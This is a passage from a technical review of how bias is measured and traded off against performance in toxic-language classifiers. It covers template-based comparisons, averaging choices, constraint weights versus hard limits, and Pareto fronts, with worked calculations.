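Even in a larger sample, texts with different words would differ in other ways too. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoided this problem by testing four current language models on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven groups. They compared each group's error rate with the average for the other six on the same templates.

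Comparing groups on identical templates made a large difference for false positives. On the full test suite, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false positives for Black people were reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes for only some groups. On identical templates, its excess for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points. A radar plot of the raw rates would have shown a large spike for Black people, mostly because of the choice of test sentences.

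By contrast, Hy4 Preview's false negative rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for hateful statements about women than for the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash's was 4.4 points higher. Using identical templates also gives every group the same number of examples, which removes the rare-word problem, but the sentences are artificial and may not represent how people write.

### Choosing an average

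Averaging the terms removes the dependence on axis order and always gives a ranking, though the ranking depends on the kind of average. Han and colleagues use the generalised mean to describe many of the options:

M_p = ((v₁^p + v₂^p + … + vₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and with p = 2 it is the quadratic mean. As p grows, the largest values count for more. The result is the maximum at p = ∞ and the minimum at p = −∞. FPED corresponds to p = 1, since it is the ordinary mean multiplied by the number of terms.

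The choice of p changes how successful ID-XCB appears on its five Instagram words, but hardly matters on Vine (own calculation except for the means).

| | Plain model | ID-XCB | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: mean | 0.829 | 0.340 | 59% |
| Instagram: quadratic mean | 0.853 | 0.413 | 52% |
| Instagram: maximum | 0.929 | 0.706 | 24% |
| Vine: mean | 0.454 | 0.179 | 61% |
| Vine: quadratic mean | 0.516 | 0.212 | 59% |
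| Vine: maximum | 0.900 | 0.338 | 62% |

The choice of summary statistic can also change which model ranks as less biased. A hypothetical classifier with an FPRD of 0.38 on each of the five Instagram words would be more biased than ID-XCB by the mean, but less biased by the quadratic mean and the maximum.

Averaging doesn't cancel the noise from rare words, because FPRD is an absolute value and errors in either direction increase it. If a classifier ignores a word and has an overall FPR of 0.071, its expected FPRD for that word is 0.13 when the word appears in one harmless session, 0.07 when it appears in ten, and 0.02 when it appears in a hundred (own calculation). Fifty words that each appear once would add about 6.6 to FPED, as much as the whole FPED of some models in Yi and Zubiaga's same-platform tests.

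Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this problem in all six summaries of group differences that they examined, including the mean gap, the maximum gap and the variance. For the variance they give the exact size of the error:

expected observed variance = true variance between groups + average sampling variance of the groups' scores.

One of their simulations has 100 groups of 50 people, all with a true accuracy of 0.8. The true variance between groups is zero, but the expected observed variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, as if group accuracy typically differed from the mean by nearly 6 percentage points.

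The remedy is to subtract an estimate of the sampling variance. Lum and colleagues resample the test data many times to get an uncertainty interval, which adds more variance, so they subtract that too. In their simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value at most 15% of the time with neither correction and at least 93% of the time with both.

The correction can change the conclusion. On census data used to predict income, the uncorrected intervals indicated that the true positive rate differed between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero for both. Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups, though simpler, could further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

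Another option is to weight each group by its size. A word that appears in one of 315 harmless sessions and has an FPRD of 0.929 would then add 0.003 to the average, while a word that appears in 300 of them and has an FPRD of 0.04 would add 0.038 (own calculation). This suppresses the noise, but Ferrara and colleagues cite the objection that it may fail to protect small groups even when the bias against them is severe.

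### What goes into the average

Before choosing p, one has to decide what to average. Han and colleagues distinguish between each group's own score, its gap from the average, and its ratio to the average. In the comment example from the first section, the FPR gaps for "gay" and "Christian" are 0.20 and 0.05, and the ratios are 3 and 0.5.

If every FPR in the example halved, the gaps would halve, but the ratios would stay the same. If the other FPRs instead rose to 0.30, the rate for comments with "gay", the gaps would disappear and the ratios would become 1, so only the scores would show this levelling down (own calculation).

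Han and colleagues recommend scores when the aim is to help the worst-off group, and gaps or ratios when the aim is equality between groups. Gaps are easier to read because they are on the same scale as the scores, while ratios suit rules such as requiring every group's rate to be at least 80% of the reference rate. A large positive p emphasises the worst cases for gaps, where high values are bad, but p should be negative for scores such as the true positive rate, where low values are bad. Jigsaw's toxicity competition used p = −5 on scores for each group.

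A classifier with more than two labels needs a second average. Han and colleagues test models that predict a person's profession from a biography, with 28 professions and four groups defined by gender and economic status, which gives 112 true positive rates. They first combine the gaps between groups within each profession, weighting every group equally, and then take the quadratic mean over the professions, so that professions with larger gaps count for more.

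Averaging over professions before comparing the groups can hide bias. Suppose a model recognises 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses, but 70% of female surgeons and 90% of male surgeons. Averaging first gives 80% for both women and men, so the measured bias is zero. Comparing the groups within each profession first gives an average gap of 0.10 in both professions, and an overall value of 0.10 (own calculation).

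When there are only two labels, many studies skip the second step and measure bias on the positive label alone. For a comment filter, this would capture bias in missed abuse but not in wrongful flags. Because there are so many choices, Han and colleagues ask researchers to report the size of each group, the underlying metric, the unit and both averages, and to explain why they chose those averages.

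Borkan and colleagues prefer to keep several numbers for each group. Their five metrics distinguish, for example, a model that scores all comments about a group too high from one that cannot tell toxic comments about the group from harmless ones. In one of their simulated cases, however, the scores for a group have the same averages as those for other comments but are more spread out, and none of the five metrics detects this difference.

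### Joining several kinds of bias

Some studies use the word "joint" for a metric that combines only bias measures. Cheng, Ge and Liu (2022), in *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*, define a "joint bias metric" as the sum of FPED and FNED over gender, race and religion. They tested it on 403,957 comments from Jigsaw's data and reported AUC, F1 and accuracy separately.

The plain model had a total bias of 117.50, and the model debiased for all three attributes had 30.65. These totals are not directly comparable because Cheng and colleagues measured them differently. They compared each group's error rates with the rates for all comments for the plain model, but only with the rates for comments that mention the same attribute, such as race, for the jointly debiased model.

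Suppose the FPR is 0.30 for comments mentioning Black people, 0.28 for comments mentioning white people, 0.29 for both groups combined and 0.10 overall. The first method gives a racial FPED of 0.38, and the second gives 0.02 for the same classifier (own calculation). Some of the reported reduction may therefore come from the change of definition.

Four of the models were measured in the same way.

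| Debiased for | AUC | F1 | Gender bias | Racial bias | Religious bias | Total bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race | 87.38 | 55.30 | 6.98 | 8.28 | 22.13 | 37.40 |
| Gender and religion | 87.61 | 55.43 | 6.13 | 5.97 | 22.88 | 34.98 |
| Race and religion | 86.86 | 54.52 | 4.44 | 5.98 | 22.37 | 32.79 |
| All three | 87.62 | 54.74 | 5.65 | 4.72 | 20.29 | 30.65 |

Surprisingly, the model with the least gender bias is the only one not debiased for gender, which the total does not show. Religion also has a large influence on the total. It accounts for about two thirds of the last model's total, and it has three groups in the sum while gender and race have two each.

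Even if the total is a fair summary of bias, it isn't enough to determine which model is best. The model debiased for all three attributes has 4.33 points less bias than the one debiased for gender and religion, but its F1 is 0.69 points lower.

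## Constraint weights: setting the balance during training

A developer who debiases a classifier during training has to strike a balance between performance and bias before there are any results to compare. There are two main ways to do this. With a penalty, the developer adds the bias metric to the loss, multiplied by a constraint weight:

minimise: loss + weight × bias

With a hard limit, the developer leaves bias out of the loss and sets the highest value that is acceptable:

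minimise: loss, subject to bias ≤ tolerance

ID-XCB penalises bias, while Gencoglu's fairness constraints set a hard limit on it. With a penalty weight of 0.5, 0.10 more bias is worth accepting if it lowers the classification loss by more than 0.05, and the developer learns only after training how much bias remains. With a hard limit, the developer chooses the tolerance for bias in advance and learns after training how much performance was lost.

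Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, prefer limits to penalties because a limit has an absolute meaning. A required recall of 80% in India means the same however many other requirements there are, whereas the weights of several penalties can interact unexpectedly. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, add that limits make developers more accountable, because anyone can see when a developer relaxes a stated limit, while lowering a weight looks like routine tuning. They accept that a penalty is more natural when low bias is a preference rather than a requirement, or when there is no clear threshold.

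### A compromise that no weight selects

The two approaches can also lead to different models. Suppose a developer can choose among three, none of which dominates another (own calculation).

| Model | Error | Bias | Error + 0.5 × bias | Error + 1 × bias | Error + 2 × bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

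B has a lower weighted sum than A only if the weight is above 0.16 / 0.14 = 1.14, and a lower sum than C only if the weight is below 0.14 / 0.16 = 0.875. No weight meets both conditions, so the weighted sum never selects B. A hard limit of 0.30 on bias does select B, because A exceeds the limit and C has a higher error.

On a graph of error against bias, B lies just beyond the straight line from A to C, on the side away from zero, so a weighted sum can never select it. If the loss and the bias are both convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) functions of the model's parameters, the trade-off curve has no dents like this one, and the right weight leads to the same model as the hard limit. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the weight and the limit can lead to different models. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a developer can't easily check for a dent, because that would require first solving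 the problem with the hard limit.

They also give a continuous example, in which the loss is cos x, the quantity to be limited is sin x, and x lies between 0 and 90 degrees. With any weight below 1, the weighted sum is lowest at 90 degrees, where the loss is 0 and the limited quantity is 1. With any weight above 1, it is lowest at 0 degrees, where these values are reversed, so no weight produces a compromise between the two.

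This is not always a loss. Someone who would trade error for bias at the same rate everywhere never prefers B, which is where the theoretical case for weighted sums starts. A developer could also send each comment at random to A or C. If bias is the gap between two groups' error rates, this mixture has an expected error of 0.25 and a bias of at most 0.25, so it beats B on both (own calculation). But the website might then flag one comment and pass an identical one.

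Even when a suitable weight exists, it can be hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, and tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They then let the weight change during training, rising while the average was too low and falling when it was higher than necessary. The speed at which the weight changes also has to be chosen, but 15 of the 20 speeds they tried reached the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They concede that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked.

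### Limits on error rates

Error rates are hard to limit during training because they jump when a prediction flips and are otherwise flat, so they have no useful gradient (the slope that training follows to lower the loss).

The usual remedy is a smooth substitute, such as the average score of harmless comments instead of the share flagged. But a model can satisfy a limit on the substitute and still violate the limit on the share flagged. Suppose every harmless comment about one group scores 0.4, while half of those about another group score 0.1 and half score 0.7. Both groups average 0.4, but with a threshold of 0.5 their false positive rates are 0 and 0.5 (own calculation).

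Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, use the substitute, which they call a proxy constraint, only where training needs a slope. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Count the actual errors and compare the rates with the limits.
2. Give more weight to the limits that the model breaks.
3. Adjust the model slightly to reduce the loss and the weighted proxies.

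Training thus uses the proxies to determine how to change the model and the real error rates to set each proxy's weight. Gencoglu uses this technique, as do Yi and Zubiaga.

The theoretical guarantee assumes a nearly perfect optimiser and covers only a random mixture of models, with at most one more model than there are limits. In practice, developers use ordinary training and often keep a single model, which has no guarantee. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) found no standard method for training neural networks under fairness limits, and no algorithm with guarantees for neural networks in general.

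They also compared penalties with hard limits on US census data. They trained networks to predict whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000 while keeping the average loss similar across five marital-status categories. With a carefully tuned weight of 0.4, the penalty performed about as well as three hard-limit algorithms, though on test data it eventually exceeded the limit for one category. The results were sensitive to the weight, and finding a good one took extra training runs. The main advantage of hard limits in this experiment was that they were easier to tune.

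### Gencoglu's four experiments

Gencoglu's limits keep each group's FPR and FNR within a tolerance of the overall rates. The method applies them only to the highest and lowest group values of each rate, so four limits are enough for any number of groups.

The experiments used tweets, posts from the social network Gab, and comments from Jigsaw's data and Wikipedia talk pages. The arrows in the table run from an ordinary model to one trained with constraints. Total bias is the sum of FPED and FNED.

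| Data and groups | Tolerance: FNR / FPR | Total bias | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw: men, women | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.147 → 0.031 | 0.51 → 0.54 | 0.39 → 0.59 | 0.75 → 0.49 |
| Twitter: five languages | 0.15 / 0.10 | 1.781 → 1.579 | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.79 → 0.70 |
| Wiki: older and newer comments | 0.005 / 0.005 | 0.018 → 0.001 | 0.77 → 0.84 | 0.73 → 0.91 | 0.82 → 0.78 |
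| Gab: religion, race, nationality | 0.10 / 0.15 | 1.203 → 0.872 | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.34 → 0.46 | 0.65 → 0.48 |

Gencoglu concludes that reducing bias improved the models rather than impairing them. The F1 and MCC scores support this. F1 held steady or rose, while MCC rose on all four datasets and for ten of the twelve groups. The largest fall in MCC, from 0.473 to 0.412, was for posts about nationality on Gab, which the ordinary model had handled best of the three Gab groups.

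However, recall fell on every dataset. On Jigsaw, the ordinary model missed a quarter of the toxic comments and the constrained model missed half. In the test set of about 60,600 comments, the constrained model missed roughly 1,800 more toxic comments and wrongly flagged roughly 5,800 fewer comments. A website would prefer the ordinary model's performance if it considered a missed toxic comment more than about three times as bad as a wrongful flag (own calculation).

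Bias may have fallen partly because the model flagged fewer comments. On Jigsaw, the overall FPR fell from about 0.15 to 0.04, and FPED fell from 0.116 to 0.031. Both shrank to between a quarter and a third of their earlier values, so the gaps hardly changed relative to the FPR (own calculation). The improvement in FNED looks more substantial, since it fell from 0.031 to 0.001 while the number of misses doubled. Gencoglu does not report a comparison with the ordinary model at a higher threshold, which would be useful because that model would also flag fewer comments.

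Gencoglu gives a similar explanation for Jigsaw and Gab, where most of the bias was in false positives: false positive rates have less room to differ as they approach zero. But recall also fell on Twitter and Wiki, where most of the bias was in false negatives, and Gencoglu has no explanation for that.

The limits were also not always met in practice. On the Twitter test data, FNED was 1.316, slightly higher than before, although it could not have exceeded 0.75 if every language had stayed within the tolerance of 0.15 (own calculation). Gencoglu notes that several groups on Twitter and Gab remained outside the permitted range. Tightening the tolerances might not help, because it can lead to a constant classifier or prevent training from converging. The tolerances differ by a factor of 30 between datasets, and Gencoglu gives no rule for choosing them.

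### The weight and the layer in ID-XCB

Yi and Zubiaga tried ten constraint weights, from 0.1 to 1.0, in their cross-platform tests. In both directions, F1 rose with the weight, peaked at 0.6 or 0.7 and then dropped sharply. They take this as a sign that excessive debiasing during training may not generalise well.

They present the sweep as a way to balance performance and bias, but it plots only F1, so choosing the weight with the best F1 ignores bias. If bias on the new platform fell steadily as the weight rose, weights below the F1 peak had both lower F1 and more bias, and the choice lay between about 0.7 and 1.0. If bias rose instead, the lower weights traded some F1 for less bias. Yi and Zubiaga write that heavy debiasing can improve performance on a new platform while increasing bias there, so a rise in bias is a serious possibility.

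ID-XCB's second setting is which layer of the language model supplies the classifier's input. The versions of BERT and RoBERTa used here have 12 layers. Yi and Zubiaga measured F1 and FPED for each layer relative to the last one. They judged layer 10 the best compromise for transfer from Instagram to Vine and layer 8 the best for transfer from Vine to Instagram, but gave no formula for the comparison.

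Layers 5 and 8 reportedly had the least bias from Instagram to Vine, although their performance was at opposite extremes. This is good evidence that bias and performance don't have to rise and fall together. But taken literally, this means one of these two layers had the best performance and less bias than layer 10, so layer 10 could not have been the best compromise. The description may have the two directions mixed up, since layer 8 is also the layer chosen for Vine to Instagram.

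### Why a weight is not a price

A constraint weight has no fixed meaning outside the study that uses it, partly because FPED and FNED grow with the number of terms. Cheng, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Toxicity Detection via Sequential Decisions*, used the same 2,218 Instagram sessions as Yi and Zubiaga. But they compared sessions with and without swear words, and sessions in four dialects, rather than 253 separate words. Their models had total biases of 0.31 to 0.94, while those in Yi and Zubiaga's same-platform tests ranged from about 16 to 36. With a weight of 0.6, the penalty would be 0.2 to 0.6 in the first study and 10 to 22 in the second (own calculation).

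The scale of the loss also matters. ID-XCB measures classification errors with cross-entropy, which averages 0.69 for a model that gives both labels a probability of 50%. A penalty of 10 is far larger than that, even though a weight of 0.6 sounds moderate. The balance also depends on whether a program adds up the loss or averages it. With batches of 16 sessions, a developer who switched from averaging to adding would need a weight 16 times as large to keep the same balance (own calculation).

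The weight needed depends on the definition of bias, even with the same data and form of penalty. *MIFair* gives an example from census data, with eight groups defined by race, sex and family relationship. Bringing every gap in demographic parity within 0.2 required a weight of at least 0.16. For equal opportunity, the same threshold required about 12.6, roughly 80 times as much. The gaps in overall accuracy were within 0.2 without any penalty. *MIFair* uses mutual information for all three definitions, but cautions that the raw values are not directly comparable between them.

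Raising the weight on one kind of bias can also increase another kind. Cheng and colleagues gave swear-word bias and dialect bias separate weights, held one at 0.5 and raised the other from 0 to 1. The bias whose weight they raised went down, and the other went up. The effect of a weight on one bias therefore depends on the other terms in the sum.

### Letting users set the weights

Some recent work lets the people a classifier affects choose the weights. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) lets users divide weight among eight fairness measures and set λ, the overall weight of fairness relative to the loss. Each measure is a ratio between two groups, with 1 meaning parity. The eight measures come from three choices: whether to compare individuals or group averages, whether to accept existing differences between groups as legitimate, and whether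 to count everyone or only people whose true label is positive.

They tested the idea on four datasets and used two as case studies. COMPAS contains criminal records for predicting reoffending, and MEPS contains health survey data for predicting who will need at least ten medical visits in a year. In the table, the individual measure compares similar people from different groups who all have a positive true label, and the group measure compares average predictions for everyone. The overall weight was 3 for COMPAS and 2 for MEPS.

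| Weights: individual / group | COMPAS: individual | Group | Accuracy | MEPS: individual | Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 92.62% | 0.87 | 0.92 | 84.69% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.66% | 0.81 | 0.93 | 85.07% |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 96.31% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 85.41% |

On COMPAS, equal weights produced unequal fairness, with the individual measure at 0.70 and the group measure at 0.92. More weight did not always bring more fairness. With λ at 1 and all the weight on the individual measure, that measure reached 0.83 and accuracy was 94.25%. In the first row of the table, the individual measure has an effective weight of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 (own calculation), yet both the measure and the accuracy are lower. The small weight on the group measure may be part of the reason. In a separate sweep on COMPAS, raising the weight on group fairness when group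 fairness was already close to 1 made both fairness measures worse.

Users therefore need to see what each set of weights produces before they choose one. Rahman and colleagues used earlier literature to assign preferences to hypothetical groups, such as civil rights organisations and public safety advocates. For each group, they searched many weightings to generate candidate models, then picked the one that did best on the group's preferred measure while losing no more than five percentage points of accuracy.

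*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) lets users choose a fairness metric instead of setting weights. The method then searches for the model that scores best on that metric among those where no group's performance can improve without another's getting worse. This rules out levelling down that benefits nobody. However, the method builds on weighted sums of the groups' results, so with neural networks it may miss compromises like model B.

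Hard limits also have a scale problem when there are several metrics. *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of how stakeholders without AI expertise assess fairness, found that most participants applied different metrics to different personal features. They generally set strict thresholds but did not agree on the values. The study describes how the chosen metrics can be combined by requiring all of them to pass, weighting them, or ranking them by priority. It also cautions that thresholds on a 0% to 100% scale may not be comparable across metrics. A 5% tolerance, for example, might be easy to meet for one metric and nearly impossible for another.

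## Pareto fronts: comparing methods without a common score

A developer can train many models, discard the dominated ones and choose from the rest, which form the Pareto front. This avoids fixing a weight or a limit before training.

### Finding the front

We can sort six invented models by F1, best first, then go down the list and keep a model only if its FPR gap is smaller than every gap above it.

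| Model | F1 | FPR gap | Smallest gap above it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.86 | 0.20 | none | kept |
| Q | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.20 | kept |
| R | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.15 | dropped, because Q dominates it |
| S | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | kept |
| T | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.05 | dropped, because S dominates it |
| U | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.05 | kept |

The rule works because every model higher in the list has a better F1, so a model further down is non-dominated only if its gap is smaller than all of theirs.

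Anyone who prefers a higher F1 and a smaller gap can safely drop R and T, however they weigh the two. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) states that dominated settings can be removed "without loss of optimality". The front also keeps Q, a compromise that no weighted sum would select.

The front does not determine which of P, Q, S and U to use. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that dominance is only a partial order, which means that it leaves some pairs unranked, so there is generally no single best model. The front does show how much F1 each step gives up to shrink the gap. Moving from S to U lowers F1 by 0.10 and the gap by only 0.03, so U suits only someone who would give up more than 0.33 of F1 to shrink the gap by 0.10.

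Useless classifiers can be on the Pareto front too. In the comment example from the first section, a classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 0.33 and a gap of zero. If we added it to the table as a seventh model, it would be on the front because no other model has a gap of zero. FC-BERT, the nearly constant classifier in Yi and Zubiaga's Instagram-to-Vine test, is undominated for the same reason. Requiring a minimum F1 would exclude both, but someone has to choose that minimum.

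### From models to methods

A debiasing method with a trade-off setting can produce many models, so comparing two methods means comparing two sets of models. To draw a method's trade-off curve, a developer trains a model at each of several settings, plots the models' performance against their fairness and removes the dominated points. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, prefer this plot to graphing performance and fairness separately against the setting, because it shows the greatest fairness available at each level of performance. It also leaves out the settings, which are not comparable between methods.

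Straight lines between the points suggest models that nobody has trained. A staircase is more conservative because, at each level of performance, it shows only the fairest trained model that reaches that level.

If one method's curve is better everywhere, that method is the better choice however the user weighs performance against bias. But if the curves cross, the choice depends on which trade-off the user wants. Suppose method X can reach a gap of 0.15 with an F1 of at least 0.85, or a gap of 0.10 with an F1 of at least 0.80. With the same F1 minimums, method Y reaches gaps of 0.20 and 0.04. A website that needs an F1 of at least 0.85 should choose X, and one that accepts 0.80 should choose Y.

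Han and colleagues compared ways of debiasing two classifiers, one for the sentiment of tweets and one for professions in biographies. Many of the methods' trade-off curves overlapped, and some crossed several times, so they compared the fairest model from each method that lost at most 5% of accuracy, then did the same with 10%. On the tweets, the best method depended on the limit. A version of their adversarial training with several discriminators (the models that try to detect a person's group) was fairest at 5%, and the version with a single discriminator was fairest at 10%.

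### Learning a whole front for toxic language

Training a separate model for every setting is slow. Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, trained a single system that can produce a classifier for any setting. Their bias metric is the difference in accuracy between two groups. Like other error rates, accuracy has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth loss called Group Accuracy Parity (GAP):

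GAP = (loss on group 1 − loss on group 0)²

Each group's loss is a cross-entropy that gives extra weight to the rarer label. Two groups can have the same loss but different accuracies, so Gupta and colleagues go too far in describing a one-to-one correspondence between GAP and the accuracy difference. Suppose a classifier gives every post in one group a 55% probability of its correct label. In the other group, it gives 80% of the posts an 80% probability of the correct label and the rest a 12% probability. Without the extra weights, the average loss is 0.60 in both groups, but the accuracies are 100% and 80% (own calculation). In their experiments, though, lowering GAP did bring the accuracies together.

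The system minimises α × classification loss + (1 − α) × fairness loss, where α is the trade-off setting. A hypernetwork, a neural network that generates another network's weights, learns how the best classifier changes with α. A user can pick a value of α and extract the matching classifier. Training five BERT classifiers separately would take about 500 minutes, while the hypernetwork takes about 260, including 20 to extract each one. At these rates, the hypernetwork saves time when a user needs three or more classifiers (own calculation).

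The main reason to compute the whole front is that people may not know their preferences until they see the available trade-offs. A user who has to choose a weight or a tolerance in advance is guessing how much performance they will lose by making the classifier fairer. If the loss turns out to be small, they may want much more fairness than they had planned. However, a developer who chooses after seeing the results can more easily justify whichever model is convenient, and Ramirez and colleagues value hard limits for the accountability they provide.

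Gupta and colleagues tested three architectures (a convolutional network, a recurrent network called a BiLSTM, and BERT) on two datasets. One has 24,783 tweets, grouped by whether a model classified the author's dialect as African American or Standard American English. The other has comments about women or men. Without debiasing, all three architectures were 6 to 7 percentage points less accurate on the African American English tweets, and 4 to 5 points less accurate on comments about men than on those about women.

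They compared GAP with two earlier fairness losses. CLA penalises differences between each group's loss and the overall loss for the same label, and ADV is a form of adversarial training. The table gives BERT's accuracy and accuracy gap on the tweets, in percentage points.

| α | GAP: accuracy / gap / F1 | CLA: accuracy / gap / F1 | ADV: accuracy / gap / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no debiasing) | 88.9 / 5.9 / 0.71 | 88.9 / 5.9 / 0.71 | 88.9 / 5.9 / 0.71 |
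| 0.75 | 88.5 / 4.2 / 0.70 | 88.6 / 5.0 / 0.69 | 88.2 / 4.7 / 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 88.1 / 2.7 / 0.69 | 88.3 / 3.7 / 0.67 | 87.4 / 3.2 / 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 87.7 / 1.2 / 0.67 | 87.9 / 2.4 / 0.65 | 86.8 / 2.7 / 0.64 |
| 0 | 87.3 / 0.1 / 0.66 | 87.6 / 0.9 / 0.64 | 86.3 / 2.4 / 0.61 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that GAP gives the best trade-off at every value of α. Their results clearly support this over ADV, since a GAP model dominates each of ADV's four debiased models. They support it less clearly over CLA. At each α, GAP has a smaller gap but also slightly lower accuracy, and values of α may not be comparable between two different losses. On accuracy and gap, neither method has a debiased model that dominates one of the other's. If each method's points are joined by straight lines, the two curves differ by little more than 0.1 points of accuracy at most over the gaps they share, while the reported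 spread in accuracy over five runs is 0.1 to 0.5 points. GAP's clearest advantage over CLA is that it reaches gaps below 0.9, which CLA does not.

Replacing accuracy with F1 changes the result, and a GAP model then dominates every debiased CLA model (own calculation). Whether the Pareto front can be used to rank the two methods therefore depends on the performance metric.

The choice of performance metric also changes how much performance debiasing appears to sacrifice. On the comments about women and men, GAP cut the gap from 3.9 points to 0.3. Accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 84.4%, but F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.58. CLA ended with the same accuracy and F1 as GAP, but with a gap of 1.8 points.

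The comparison also favours GAP because the test measured the accuracy difference, which only GAP targets. CLA aims at equal false negative rates and ADV at equal false positive rates. With α at 0, accuracy on the African American English tweets rose from 84.5% to 87.3%, but the difference also shrank because accuracy on the other tweets fell from 90.4% to 87.4%.

A computed front only estimates the best available trade-offs. In *Fairly Accurate*, an earlier version of this work, Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues (2022) computed fronts for the same three architectures with two hypernetworks and got visibly different curves. They attribute the difference to one hypernetwork's reliance on conditions that guarantee optimal results only for convex functions. A method can therefore look worse than a rival because of how its front was computed.

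### How more metrics weaken dominance

Gupta and colleagues used one bias metric at a time. Different stakeholders may need different measures of fairness, as Maria De-Arteaga, who worked on the study, points out in Texas McCombs' *To Spot Toxic Speech Online, Try AI*. Adding those measures to the comparison makes the front less useful, because each new metric can keep a weak method from being dominated.

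Suppose ten methods get independent random scores on two metrics, so that none is really better than another. Sort them by the first metric, best first. The method in place k is undominated only if it has the best score on the second metric among the first k methods. Each of those k methods is equally likely to have it, so the probability is 1/k. The expected number of undominated methods is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 = 2.93.

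With three metrics, sort by the first one again. The method in place k is now undominated if it belongs to the front of the first k methods on the other two metrics. By the result just derived, that front has an average of Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k members. All k methods are equally likely to belong to it, so the probability is Hₖ/k, and the expected number is

H₁/1 + H₂/2 + … + H₁₀/10 = 1 + 0.75 + 0.61 + … + 0.29 = 5.06.

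Repeating the argument gives 6.9 for four metrics and 8.1 for five. With eight, the number used in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, it gives 9.7, so dominance would eliminate almost no methods (own calculation).

Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, give a general formula that yields the same values. They also prove that when a large number n of random points is compared on about 2.9 × ln n metrics, only about one point is dominated on average, so dominance rules out almost none of them. For ten methods, that would be between six and seven metrics.

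Real metrics are not independent. If two bias metrics always rank the methods in the same order, the second adds nothing to the front. If methods that perform better tend to be more biased, more methods are undominated than chance would predict. Yi and Zubiaga compared eight models on F1, FPED and FNED. With random scores, about 4.5 of the eight would be undominated. When they trained and tested on the same platform, only two models were undominated on Instagram and two on Vine, so the front narrowed the choice usefully. In the cross-platform tests, five were undominated when training on Instagram and testing on Vine, and six when training on Vine and testing on Instagram (own calculation), so dominance eliminated no more models than it would have with random scores.

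### Searching over several fairness metrics

Some researchers accept the larger front because they want to see how the fairness metrics conflict. *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework* (Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) presents ManyFairHPO, which searches over a model's ordinary training settings, such as the depth of a decision tree, to find the best trade-offs between F1 and four fairness metrics at once. Three of the metrics compare groups: demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. The fourth measures whether people with the same true label get the same prediction.

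They ran it on five tabular datasets with three types of model, and compared it with separate searches that each optimized F1 and one fairness metric. The quality of the two-metric fronts from the two approaches had a correlation of 0.991. This suggests that searching for everything at once reduces the quality of the fronts very little, although the correlation would also be high if one approach were always slightly worse.

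Robertson and colleagues also compared ManyFairHPO with exponentiated gradient reduction, a debiasing method they applied to the most accurate model from each search. For demographic parity, ManyFairHPO dominated it in nine of 12 combinations of dataset and model type, and lost in one. For equalised odds, it lost in three. A front with many models has more chances to dominate a rival than a single model does, so these results do not show that ordinary tuning debiases better at every trade-off.

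The conflicts between fairness metrics differed by dataset, so it makes sense to examine them before choosing a metric. But someone still has to pick a model from the Pareto front. Each search could evaluate up to 1,000 configurations. Among 1,000 independent random results, about 7 would be undominated on two metrics and about 157 on five (own calculation), too many to inspect one by one.

Robertson and colleagues solve this with weights. In their case study on law school admissions, a hypothetical university and its diversity committee first give equal weight to F1 and demographic parity. They then compare two models from the fronts. The one chosen for demographic parity accepts 13% of Black applicants and the one chosen for individual fairness accepts 8%, but the first also accepts more unqualified Black applicants. Worried that these students might struggle and reinforce prejudice, the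 two parties change the weights to 0.5 for F1, 0.2 for demographic parity and 0.3 for individual fairness. This invented example illustrates how people's preferences might change once they see the options. The final choice still comes from a weighted sum, though the fronts informed the weights.

### Lucky points and error bars

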